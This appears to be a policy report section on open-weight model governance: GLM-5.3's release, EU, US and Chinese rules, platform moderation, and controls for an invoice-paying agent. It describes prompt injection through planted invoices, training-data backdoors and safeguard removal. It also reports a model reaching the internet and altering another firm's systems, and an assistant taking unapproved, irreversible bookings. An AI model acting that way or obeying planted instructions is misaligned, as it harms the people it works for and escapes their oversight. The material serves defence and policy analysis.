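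Tse and colleagues present the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, with the weights published "only once safety evaluations and release preparations were complete". Their source is Z.ai's statement of 14 August, two weeks before the weights came out, so it can show what the company planned but not what the evaluation found. Li Zixuan of Z.ai described the extra two weeks as a comprehensive safety evaluation, according to IT之家, but the model card gives no results from it. The card reports how well the model attacks software, but not how well its safeguards work or what it could do if someone fine-tuned it for harm.

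Z.ai said it had added safeguards to reject malicious requests while still allowing defensive work. In outside tests a month after publication, Fasano and colleagues got past them in most attempts. The safeguards might have been even weaker without the two-week delay. *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved.

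Two weeks was also a short time for an independent check. CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after that model's release and published its GLM-5.3 assessment 20 days after the weights came out. If Z.ai had waited for a similar assessment, it would have had the result while it could still decide not to release the weights.

The delay gave defenders little time to repair the flaws that the model had found. If, for illustration, software maintainers fix half of the remaining reported flaws every 60 days, they would have fixed about 15% after 14 days and 75% after 120 days. More than four months passed between when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders and when GLM-5.3's weights were published. Anthropic's restricted release probably helped defenders prepare more than the delay did, although people outside the programme couldn't use the model.

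GLM-5.3 is hard to place in one of the framework's zones. The partner access matches the yellow zone, which allows staged release. But the last stage gave everyone the full weights, including the people the earlier stages had kept out. To justify that, Z.ai needed to show either that the remaining risk was tolerable even for modified copies, or that the model added little to what attackers could already use. It has not published either argument in any detail.

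KIberblick makes a version of the second argument, concluding that the release of GLM-5.3 lowers the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggest. Even the most heavily compressed copy takes up 217 gigabytes, and anyone who can afford the hardware to run it could have paid $20 for access to a hosted model. This is a fair point about cost, but a hosted service can refuse a request or close an account, and KIberblick acknowledges that no provider can do this with a private copy.

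GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review only for very large hosts, and Z.ai decides the review's scope and method. A small host with no monitoring needs no review, although it may be more attractive to criminals than a large cloud company with a security team. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has an MIT licence, which does not require a review.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the most extensive legal duties for general-purpose models, which include the language models behind most agents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act covers companies outside Europe that place AI on the EU market, as Cooley explains in *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. It exempts open models from some of them:

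| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
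| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect against cyberattacks | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

To qualify as open, a model must have a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and its developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences with conditions that depend on the number of users, but allow proportionate safety conditions. GLM-5.3's condition for large hosts has features of both kinds of condition, so it is unclear whether the model qualifies.

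The last column of the table applies to models that could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate multiplies the parameters used for each token by the number of tokens, and then by six. If GLM-5.3's base had the same training as GLM-5, the result is

6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴,

which is about a third below the limit. Reinforcement learning and other later training also count, and Z.ai hasn't published how much computation they took. The Commission can designate a model below the limit because of its abilities. But the estimate shows how a simple computing threshold might miss the model that CAISI called the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

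Developers can show that they meet their duties under the Act by following a code of practice, which they can choose whether to sign. Tse and colleagues describe the code as requiring tests and incident reports. According to Özcan and colleagues, it also encourages testing and clear documentation before release because open models are hard to monitor afterward.

Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider, with duties that cover the modification. Under the Commission's guidelines, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. By the estimate above, someone modifying GLM-5.3 would have to train it on around 9.5 trillion tokens to pass that threshold. If the invoice firm fine-tuned it on 50 million tokens of email, it would use less than a hundred-thousandth of that amount.

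This test protects small firms from duties meant for model developers, but it also leaves out most people who remove safeguards, because removing them takes little computation. A person could spend a few thousand dollars making GLM-5.3 far more dangerous and still not count as its provider. Other laws may apply to them, such as those against helping someone commit a crime.

The EU amended its AI Act in 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, as Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper notes that the regulation keeps the rules for general-purpose models and mainly changes how and when other parts of the Act apply. The Commission's AI Office gained its full powers to investigate and enforce the Act on 2 August, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.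 Before then, a developer that ignored the duties for general-purpose models faced little immediate risk.

The amendments did postpone the Act's most direct rules on low-quality data, to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). They also broaden the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. The postponed rules require providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to record where their data came from, look for biases and gaps, and make the data as complete and free of errors as possible. An open licence does not exempt a high-risk system from these duties. An agent that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so the firm would have no duty under these rules to correct its supplier register.

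### What training-data disclosure can reveal

The EU's summary requirement and a similar California law are the main legal attempts to make developers describe their training data. Under the Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used and the websites they took the most text from. Larger companies have to list the top 10% of web domains by volume. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to summarize the sources and types of data they used, say whether the data includes personal or copyrighted material, and describe how they cleaned it.

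California's law covers more modifications than the EU's. A company that fine-tunes a model and offers it to the public may have to publish a summary if the fine-tuning materially changes how the model works. The invoice firm wouldn't have to, because it uses its model internally.

Such summaries help people find out whether a developer used their website or a dataset they already distrust, but they reveal much less about individual documents. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 planted documents to create a backdoor in a model. An attacker could put such documents on a website outside the top 10%, and even a summary that named the site would not list its pages. Developers could also publish an accurate summary of data full of errors, since neither law requires general-purpose training data to be true.

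Publishing all the data, as with Apertus 1.5, would let outsiders search for the planted pages. It would also raise copyright and privacy problems, and a developer would have to keep secret any dangerous material it had filtered out. A possible compromise is to keep the data private but let approved auditors search all of it.

### The United States

The federal government reviews some leading models before release, under a voluntary programme about which little is public. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wrote in August 2026 that the programme apparently excludes open-weight models. He attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association to prevent restrictions on Chinese models. He also describes the programme as voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse might face export controls or other measures.

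MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. If the exclusion works as he describes, the government could review a closed version of that model but not the open one. Meta couldn't withdraw the open version if reviewers later found a problem. A developer might publish weights partly to avoid the review.

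The House chairs who investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere propose keeping Chinese open-weight models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American alternatives. This could protect the government from a backdoor in a Chinese model or from depending on a Chinese supplier. It would do little about misuse, since criminals could still use Chinese models, and an American open model with the same abilities would be just as useful to them.

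California's SB 53, which also took effect in January 2026, applies to developers whether or not they publish their weights. Its main duties cover companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish their plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, report on each new model before or when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

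SB 53 doesn't set a level of danger above which a developer must withhold a model's weights. A company could comply by describing its tests honestly and then publishing the model, even if the tests showed that it was dangerous. The law's computing threshold is ten times the EU's, and the estimated training compute for GLM-5.3's base model is less than a tenth of the law's threshold.

### China

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which a national standards committee published on 14 September 2026, is guidance rather than law. Tse and colleagues cite it, though their text calls it version 2.0. They say the committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and their own responsibilities, and specify forbidden uses. In their summary, the committee does not ask developers to withhold dangerous weights.

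China's binding rules are the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services. Özcan and colleagues write that these apply to open and closed models but concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less attention to tests for unexpected abilities. The measures require developers to obtain training data lawfully and to improve its accuracy and diversity. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should also reject a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. This is a more concrete check on data than anything in the American laws above. But the standard's definition of harmful content includes political speech that the Chinese government forbids, so text that criticises the government can fail the check, while text with factual errors, such as a wrong tax rate, can pass.

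The Interim Measures govern services offered to the public in China. They do not cover someone in another country who downloads weights and runs an agent privately, so these controls on services do not replace testing models before their weights are published.

### The case against restriction

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that restricting American developers would not keep capable models from criminals, because developers elsewhere would still publish them. He also objects to leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that because copies spread around the world in minutes, a US ban on a model would stop legitimate American companies and researchers from using it while criminals abroad downloaded it.

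MacCarthy replies that a law can be useful without stopping everyone. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud service, and governments can order these companies to remove a model. He compares such laws to gun control, but weights are easier to copy than guns and much easier to move across a border. His argument is stronger for large models. Few people can run a model like GLM-5.3 at home, so a ban that covered cloud companies would keep many casual criminals from using it. A ban would do less against a model that fits on a laptop, or against a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre.

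He also argues that people can remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them through the provider or by training another model on their answers. This shows that closed models need testing too, but it doesn't make them equivalent to open-weight models. A provider can inspect the fine-tuning data and close the account, and training another model takes considerable skill and money.

Small developers also object that the cost of testing falls hardest on them. If a proper set of safety tests cost $500,000, it would take half the budget of a million-dollar project but only 0.05% of a billion-dollar one. The EU exemption and California's revenue limit are meant to avoid this, but they can miss a dangerous model from a small or unusually efficient developer. A threshold based on what a model can do would be more accurate, but somebody would have to test the model to apply it. Governments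 could reduce the burden by paying for the first tests, as the US and British institutes already do for some models.

Rules can also favour closed companies by requiring things that only they can do, such as blocking users or withdrawing a model. MacCarthy would instead require both open and closed developers to reduce foreseeable risks before release. Open models would still sometimes fail tests that closed models passed, because the tests would have to count what people could do with an open model after removing its safeguards. Z.ai, which competes with closed companies, accepts this disadvantage in the framework it co-wrote.

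None of these replies removes the need for agreement between countries. If only American developers had to withhold dangerous weights, attackers could use Chinese models that are a few months behind, and American firms would lose customers to Chinese developers. MacCarthy suggests making safety tests a condition of access to the US market for all models, which would give Chinese developers a reason to take part. He expects cooperation to be feasible on narrow shared concerns, such as biological weapons. According to Hall, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI safety in late September 2026. Anyone could download GLM-5.3 by then, so a new agreement could affect its successors but not the copies people already had.

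## Controls for hosting platforms and organisations that run agents

After a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies that store copies, run the model for customers or connect it to their own systems can each still prevent some harm. However, much of the evidence about hosts comes from image models, and researchers have measured only some of the controls that an organisation can put around an agent.

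### What different hosts can control

| What the company does | What it can see | What it can do | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores weights for download | Files, descriptions and the uploader's account | Scan, label or remove files and suspend accounts | Copies people have saved |
| Runs models for customers | Requests and answers | Filter or log requests and close accounts | People who download the weights instead |
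| Rents out computers | Payment details and the amount of computing | Check identities, act on complaints and end the rental | Usually, what the customer's model is doing |

A company may both store models and provide the computers that run them. Hugging Face stores models for download and also offers Spaces, a cloud service on which users run models in small apps. It can remove a model from both, but it can check a model's answers only when the model runs on Spaces.

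### Hugging Face's rules and their enforcement

Hugging Face bans illegal content and sexual material involving minors, and it can remove files or suspend accounts, according to ConductAtlas' archive of the company's terms, *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026). One clause, which ConductAtlas labels as a duty on Australian users, requires uploaders to reduce the risk that others will use their files to make child sexual abuse material or terrorist content. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the policy also forbids sexual content made without explicit consent.

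The company has enforced these rules poorly. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing apps on Spaces, using a picture of an AI-generated woman. Seven of the models undressed her in response to a plain request. Only 3% of the apps the group audited showed any sign of checking their output.

The group also ran its own app, which collected requests without producing images, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Of these requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual ones (about 61% of the total) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. People who try an image-editing app aren't typical of Hugging Face's users, so these percentages don't describe the platform as a whole. The 3% figure is better evidence about enforcement, because the apps run on Hugging Face's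 own service.

AI Forensics later built a prototype that automatically finds apps able to produce such images. A similar test for agents would be harder to design because a hacking request can be legitimate, whereas an undressed image of a real person who hasn't consented breaks the rules whatever the user's purpose.

Hugging Face has also treated similar models differently. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that in late 2023 the platform removed several models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but kept others that did much the same with Joe Biden. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This lets other users add evidence, but it also means a victim has to complain in public, and it may lead more people to the model.

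Labels can help people choose a safe model. Hugging Face shows users the results of a scan for malicious code before they download a model, according to the Australian eSafety Commissioner's *Hugging Face* page. The scan looks for code that could attack the user's computer, so it wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the weights. The invoice firm would learn more from a label that named the parent model and listed the safety tests run since the last modification.

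### What removal achieves when copies exist

In 2025, after pressure from payment processors, Civitai, another model-sharing platform, banned models that imitate real people, giving uploaders short notice. Users organised an archive and moved copies to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. But Civitai blocked many models sooner than the archivers expected, and one of them said that many thousands could no longer be backed up, according to *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Even so, the disruption was likely to be brief, according to the same article.

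The case suggests that removal works better when it is fast and platforms cooperate. A platform could share a digital fingerprint of each banned file so that other platforms can block the same file. This would stop only exact copies, because compressing the model or training it further changes the fingerprint.

Even a large fall in downloads may prevent little crime. Suppose 1,000 people a month would download an altered model, and 30 of them intend to commit fraud. The platform removes it, and 600 people give up while 400 find a copy elsewhere. If 27 of the 30 criminals are among the 400, removal has cut downloads by 60% but stopped only 10% of the criminals. Stopping those three still matters, particularly if removal causes honest users little trouble. Hugging Face has a harder decision about the thousands of models it hosts with their safeguards removed, because security testers use them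 too.

### Checks on customers

A company that runs an open model for customers can use most of the same controls as a closed model's provider. It can filter requests, limit how fast an account works and keep records for investigators. One participant in US government workshops in 2025 said that many organisations weren't monitoring whether people used fine-tuned models to make child sexual abuse material (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*).

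Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose a host has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 are criminals. A filter that catches 80% of the criminals and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 80 criminals and 999 honest customers. Closing every flagged account would mostly punish honest people, so the host needs staff to review the cases, and those staff will see private data.

A company that rents out computers has less information about how customers use them. Reading a customer's prompts would defeat much of the purpose of renting a private machine, so the company's main options are to verify who is paying and to respond to reports of attacks. It could limit identity checks to customers who rent enough hardware for the largest models, which would exempt most small businesses. Criminals might evade the checks by using stolen identities or buying access through someone else, as they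 already do with closed models. The checks would mainly hinder the use of the largest models, as would a ban on cloud hosting.

### Preparing the invoice agent

Security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand helped to write the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), according to CISA (2026). The guidance recommends giving agents low-risk tasks and introducing them in stages. It also suggests considering simpler alternatives, such as dropping an unnecessary process. The invoice firm might find that ordinary accounting software can handle most invoices. It could use the agent for the rest and, for the first few months, let the agent prepare payments but not make them.

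Before fine-tuning, the firm should record where each email came from, when, and who approved its use. It should then save the exact training set, the base model, the settings and the resulting weights. If the firm later finds that one mailbox contained planted messages, it can remove them and retrain from the clean base model. The records can also help explain odd behaviour. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective, and the team without access to the training data failed.

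The firm can't read every email, but it can check a random sample. In the shop experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, poisoning 2.5% of the training examples made a backdoor reliable. At that rate, a sample of 120 examples would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one poisoned example (1 − 0.975¹²⁰). In their web-agent experiment, poisoning only 0.5% was enough, and the firm would need a sample of about 600 for the same chance. The person checking the sample must also recognise the poisoned example, which is hard if the text looks like ordinary work. Sampling is better suited to finding common errors, such as threads in which staff approved an invoice twice.

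The firm should test the model again after every change, including a new compressed copy or a change to the harness. In *SafeTune*, harmless medical training reduced refusals from 87% to 57.5%. A test of 100 harmful requests would easily reveal a fall that large, but it wouldn't reliably reveal a fall of five points, which chance alone could produce. The firm should also test the model with planted invoices that contain hidden instructions, because a model can refuse harmful requests from its user and still obey those instructions.

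When the developer fixes a flaw, the firm would also have to download the new version, repeat its own fine-tuning and run all its tests again. This is much quicker if the firm has saved its training set.

### Limiting and approving what the agent does

Many organisations let an agent use an employee's password, according to *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST. The logs then can't show whether the employee or the agent made a payment. The invoice agent should have its own account, with temporary credentials that allow only the current task. These might let it read the invoice mailbox and supplier register and draft a payment, but not open staff files or change a supplier's bank details.

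The firm should also restrict which addresses the agent can contact. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends a strict list of approved destinations and a monitored gateway for all other necessary traffic. It advises organisations to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the organisations' security settings. The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies note that the practices may also apply to deployers.

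Permissions should depend partly on whether the firm can undo an action. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian case in which an assistant booked gym classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user hadn't approved this, and the assistant couldn't reverse it. The invoice firm can delete a draft payment but may not be able to recover money the bank has already sent.

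The FBI's advice to require approval for payments therefore makes sense for this firm, although it means giving up automatic payments of up to 2,000 euros. If the agent asked permission for five steps on each of 300 monthly invoices, the bookkeeper would get 1,500 requests a month, or about 70 per working day. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without thinking. Asking only about payments would reduce this to about 14 a day, which the bookkeeper could review in one list.

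Ordinary software should produce the list by comparing the invoice, purchase order and supplier register, because if the agent wrote it, a hijacked one could describe a false payment as routine. When bank details have changed, the bookkeeper should call the supplier on a number already on file, not the one on the invoice. NIST also warns that an agent may use a request for help to ask for a password, so staff should never give it one.

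### Memory, logs and withdrawal

Each note in the agent's memory should have a date, a source and links to any notes that came from it. The bookkeeper could then delete a planted instruction along with its copies. Bank details should stay in the supplier register and out of the notes. A regular review should look for bad habits the agent has learned from good ratings, such as approving invoices quickly to avoid complaints.

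The log should contain everything the model received, the version of the weights, each tool request and each approval. The agent should not be able to edit it. Rao and colleagues report that logging is difficult when a system is spread across several services. In this example, the harness, email provider and bank each have part of the record, so the firm should give every invoice a number that appears in all three. Logs may also contain personal data, so the firm needs to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

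The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggests alerts for unusual behaviour and a way to halt the agent. Stopping the model doesn't cancel a payment already waiting at the bank. The firm should also cancel the agent's credentials, hold pending payments, save the logs and memory, and process invoices by hand until it finds the cause. It can then restore an earlier version and test it before reconnecting it to the bank. A yearly drill would show whether staff can still do the work without the agent.

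The evidence for these controls is uneven:

| Control | Failure it addresses | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Record where data came from | Errors that nobody can trace | No direct measurement |
| Check the training set | Planted or wrong examples | The best detector caught 69% of poisoned records from web tasks; in shop tasks, the most sensitive caught 21% |
| Retest after each change | Weakened safeguards | Reveals large drops in refusals, but can miss backdoors |
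| Limit what the agent can do | Hijacking and data leaks | Blocking sends cut one attack's success from 85% to 0%, but ordinary tasks suffered |
| Require approval for payments | Payments to the wrong account | No direct measurement |
| Restrict and review memory | Planted or outdated notes | Storing only the user's words cut the same attack's success from 85% to 5% |
| Keep logs | Incidents that nobody can explain | No direct measurement |
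| Plan for withdrawal | Damage that continues after discovery | No direct measurement |

The firm can measure some of the missing effects itself by putting false invoices through a copy of the system. Suppose one in ten false invoices hijacks the agent, and the bookkeeper approves one in five of the resulting payments. Then 2% of false invoices lead to a loss. If the bookkeeper has too many requests to check and approves half of those payments instead, the rate rises to 5%, even though the model hasn't changed.

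### Standards for agents and monitoring

Most of this advice is voluntary, and technical standards for agents are still at an early stage. On 17 February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out three areas of work: industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST has since produced useful material, but its work on identity is unfinished. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), lists open questions, including how an organisation should identify its agents, and the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, with comments due by 18 December.

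The identity project covers part of the invoice firm's problem. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, it includes tracking the prompts and data behind an agent's actions, but not managing outside agents from untrusted sources. That omission will matter more as suppliers start to use agents too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that one organisation governs, agents that meet under rules several organisations have agreed, and agents that meet on the open internet. The invoice firm can set every rule for its own agents, but on a shared supplier portal it depends partly on the portal's rules. On the open internet, it may not know who runs the other agent.

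NIST's report on monitoring, known as AI 800-4, is about what happens once a system is in use. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops with more than 250 participants in total and a review of 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six kinds, which the invoice firm could apply as follows:

| Kind of monitoring | What the firm could check |
|---|---|
| Functionality | How many invoices the agent records correctly |
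| Operation | Whether the harness and its connections keep working |
| Human factors | Whether the bookkeeper reads payments before approving them |
| Security | Whether planted instructions get through |
| Compliance | Whether the firm keeps personal data longer than the law allows |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether many firms using the same model suffer the same failure |

The firm could do the first five itself, but it would need information from other users for the last. Even checking accuracy takes time, because the firm may not learn that a payment was wrong until the supplier complains weeks later. AI 800-4 collects experts' views on these difficulties and doesn't test which kinds of monitoring reduce harm. Its participants also disagreed or were unsure about who should monitor a system and who should fix it after an incident.

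### Who is liable

Suppose the invoice agent obeys a hidden instruction and pays a thief 1,800 euros. The developer never tested the model for hijacking, someone else published a compressed copy that was easier to hijack, a platform distributed that copy, and the firm let the agent pay without approval. The thief is responsible, but the firm may never find them.

When an agent causes a loss, the firm running it will often bear that loss at first, because it chose the agent's permissions and may have only a licence from the model's developer or any third-party supplier. Common licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 offer no warranty and disclaim most liability. A paid contract with a company that hosts the model might protect the firm better. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it compensates only individuals and excludes open-source software supplied outside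 commercial activity.

To recover money from someone else, the firm would have to show what that party contributed. If it has saved the weights of each version of the model, it could give each version the same invoice 100 times. If the original obeys the hidden instruction 2 times, the compressed copy 3 times and the firm's fine-tuned version 40 times, the firm's own training probably caused most of the weakness. If the original already obeys it 40 times, the problem began with the developer. In both cases, requiring approval might have prevented the loss, so several parties may share responsibility.

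Holding only the deployer liable would encourage firms to limit their agents' permissions, but a firm with twenty employees can't inspect trillions of tokens of training data. The developer can test a model once for thousands of firms, but can't foresee every change others will make to it. A fairer rule would hold each party responsible for failures it could have foreseen and prevented at reasonable cost. The developer would answer for serious flaws in the original model, the modifier for flaws it added, the host for files it kept offering after a credible warning, and the deployer for the permissions it gave the agent. This rule is less useful when the modifier is anonymous or the deployer kept no records.

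Hosts' duties are also changing. Transformer reported that the US and UK had outlawed sharing sexual images of people without their consent, but neither had explicitly banned distributing tools for making them. By July 2026, according to Engadget, the EU and the UK had taken steps towards banning apps that digitally undress people in images. Such laws give hosts a clear duty for one harmful use, but they don't settle who pays when a general-purpose agent makes a mistake.

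### People who ignore the rules

These controls depend on people being willing to use them. A criminal who runs a private copy of a model will not limit its permissions or require human approval for its actions. Hosts can hinder a criminal who needs to download the model or rent computers, but not one who is already running it on their own machine.

Potential victims need defences that work whichever model the attacker uses, such as installing security updates quickly. As AI speeds up attacks, firms have less time to do this. Suppose attackers begin to exploit a flaw five days after its fix comes out. A firm that installs the fix after 30 days is exposed for 25 days, while one that installs it after three days is not exposed. If AI lets attackers start after one day, the exposure rises to 29 days for the slow firm and two for the fast one. Faster updates would still prevent most of the exposure,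 though a rushed update can break a system the firm needs.

Small firms often have nobody to do this work, so software makers could help most by installing urgent fixes automatically. Firms can also cancel old passwords and access keys, which would have stopped the Greek mailbox intrusion described earlier. Banks can counter false invoices by checking whether the name on a payment matches the account and by delaying large first payments to a new account. These measures also protect people who don't use AI, but they cost money and slow some legitimate payments.

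Software updates do not help against biological attacks. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and health services can get better at detecting outbreaks and producing vaccines. Screening works only if nearly all suppliers take part, because a buyer rejected by one company can try another.
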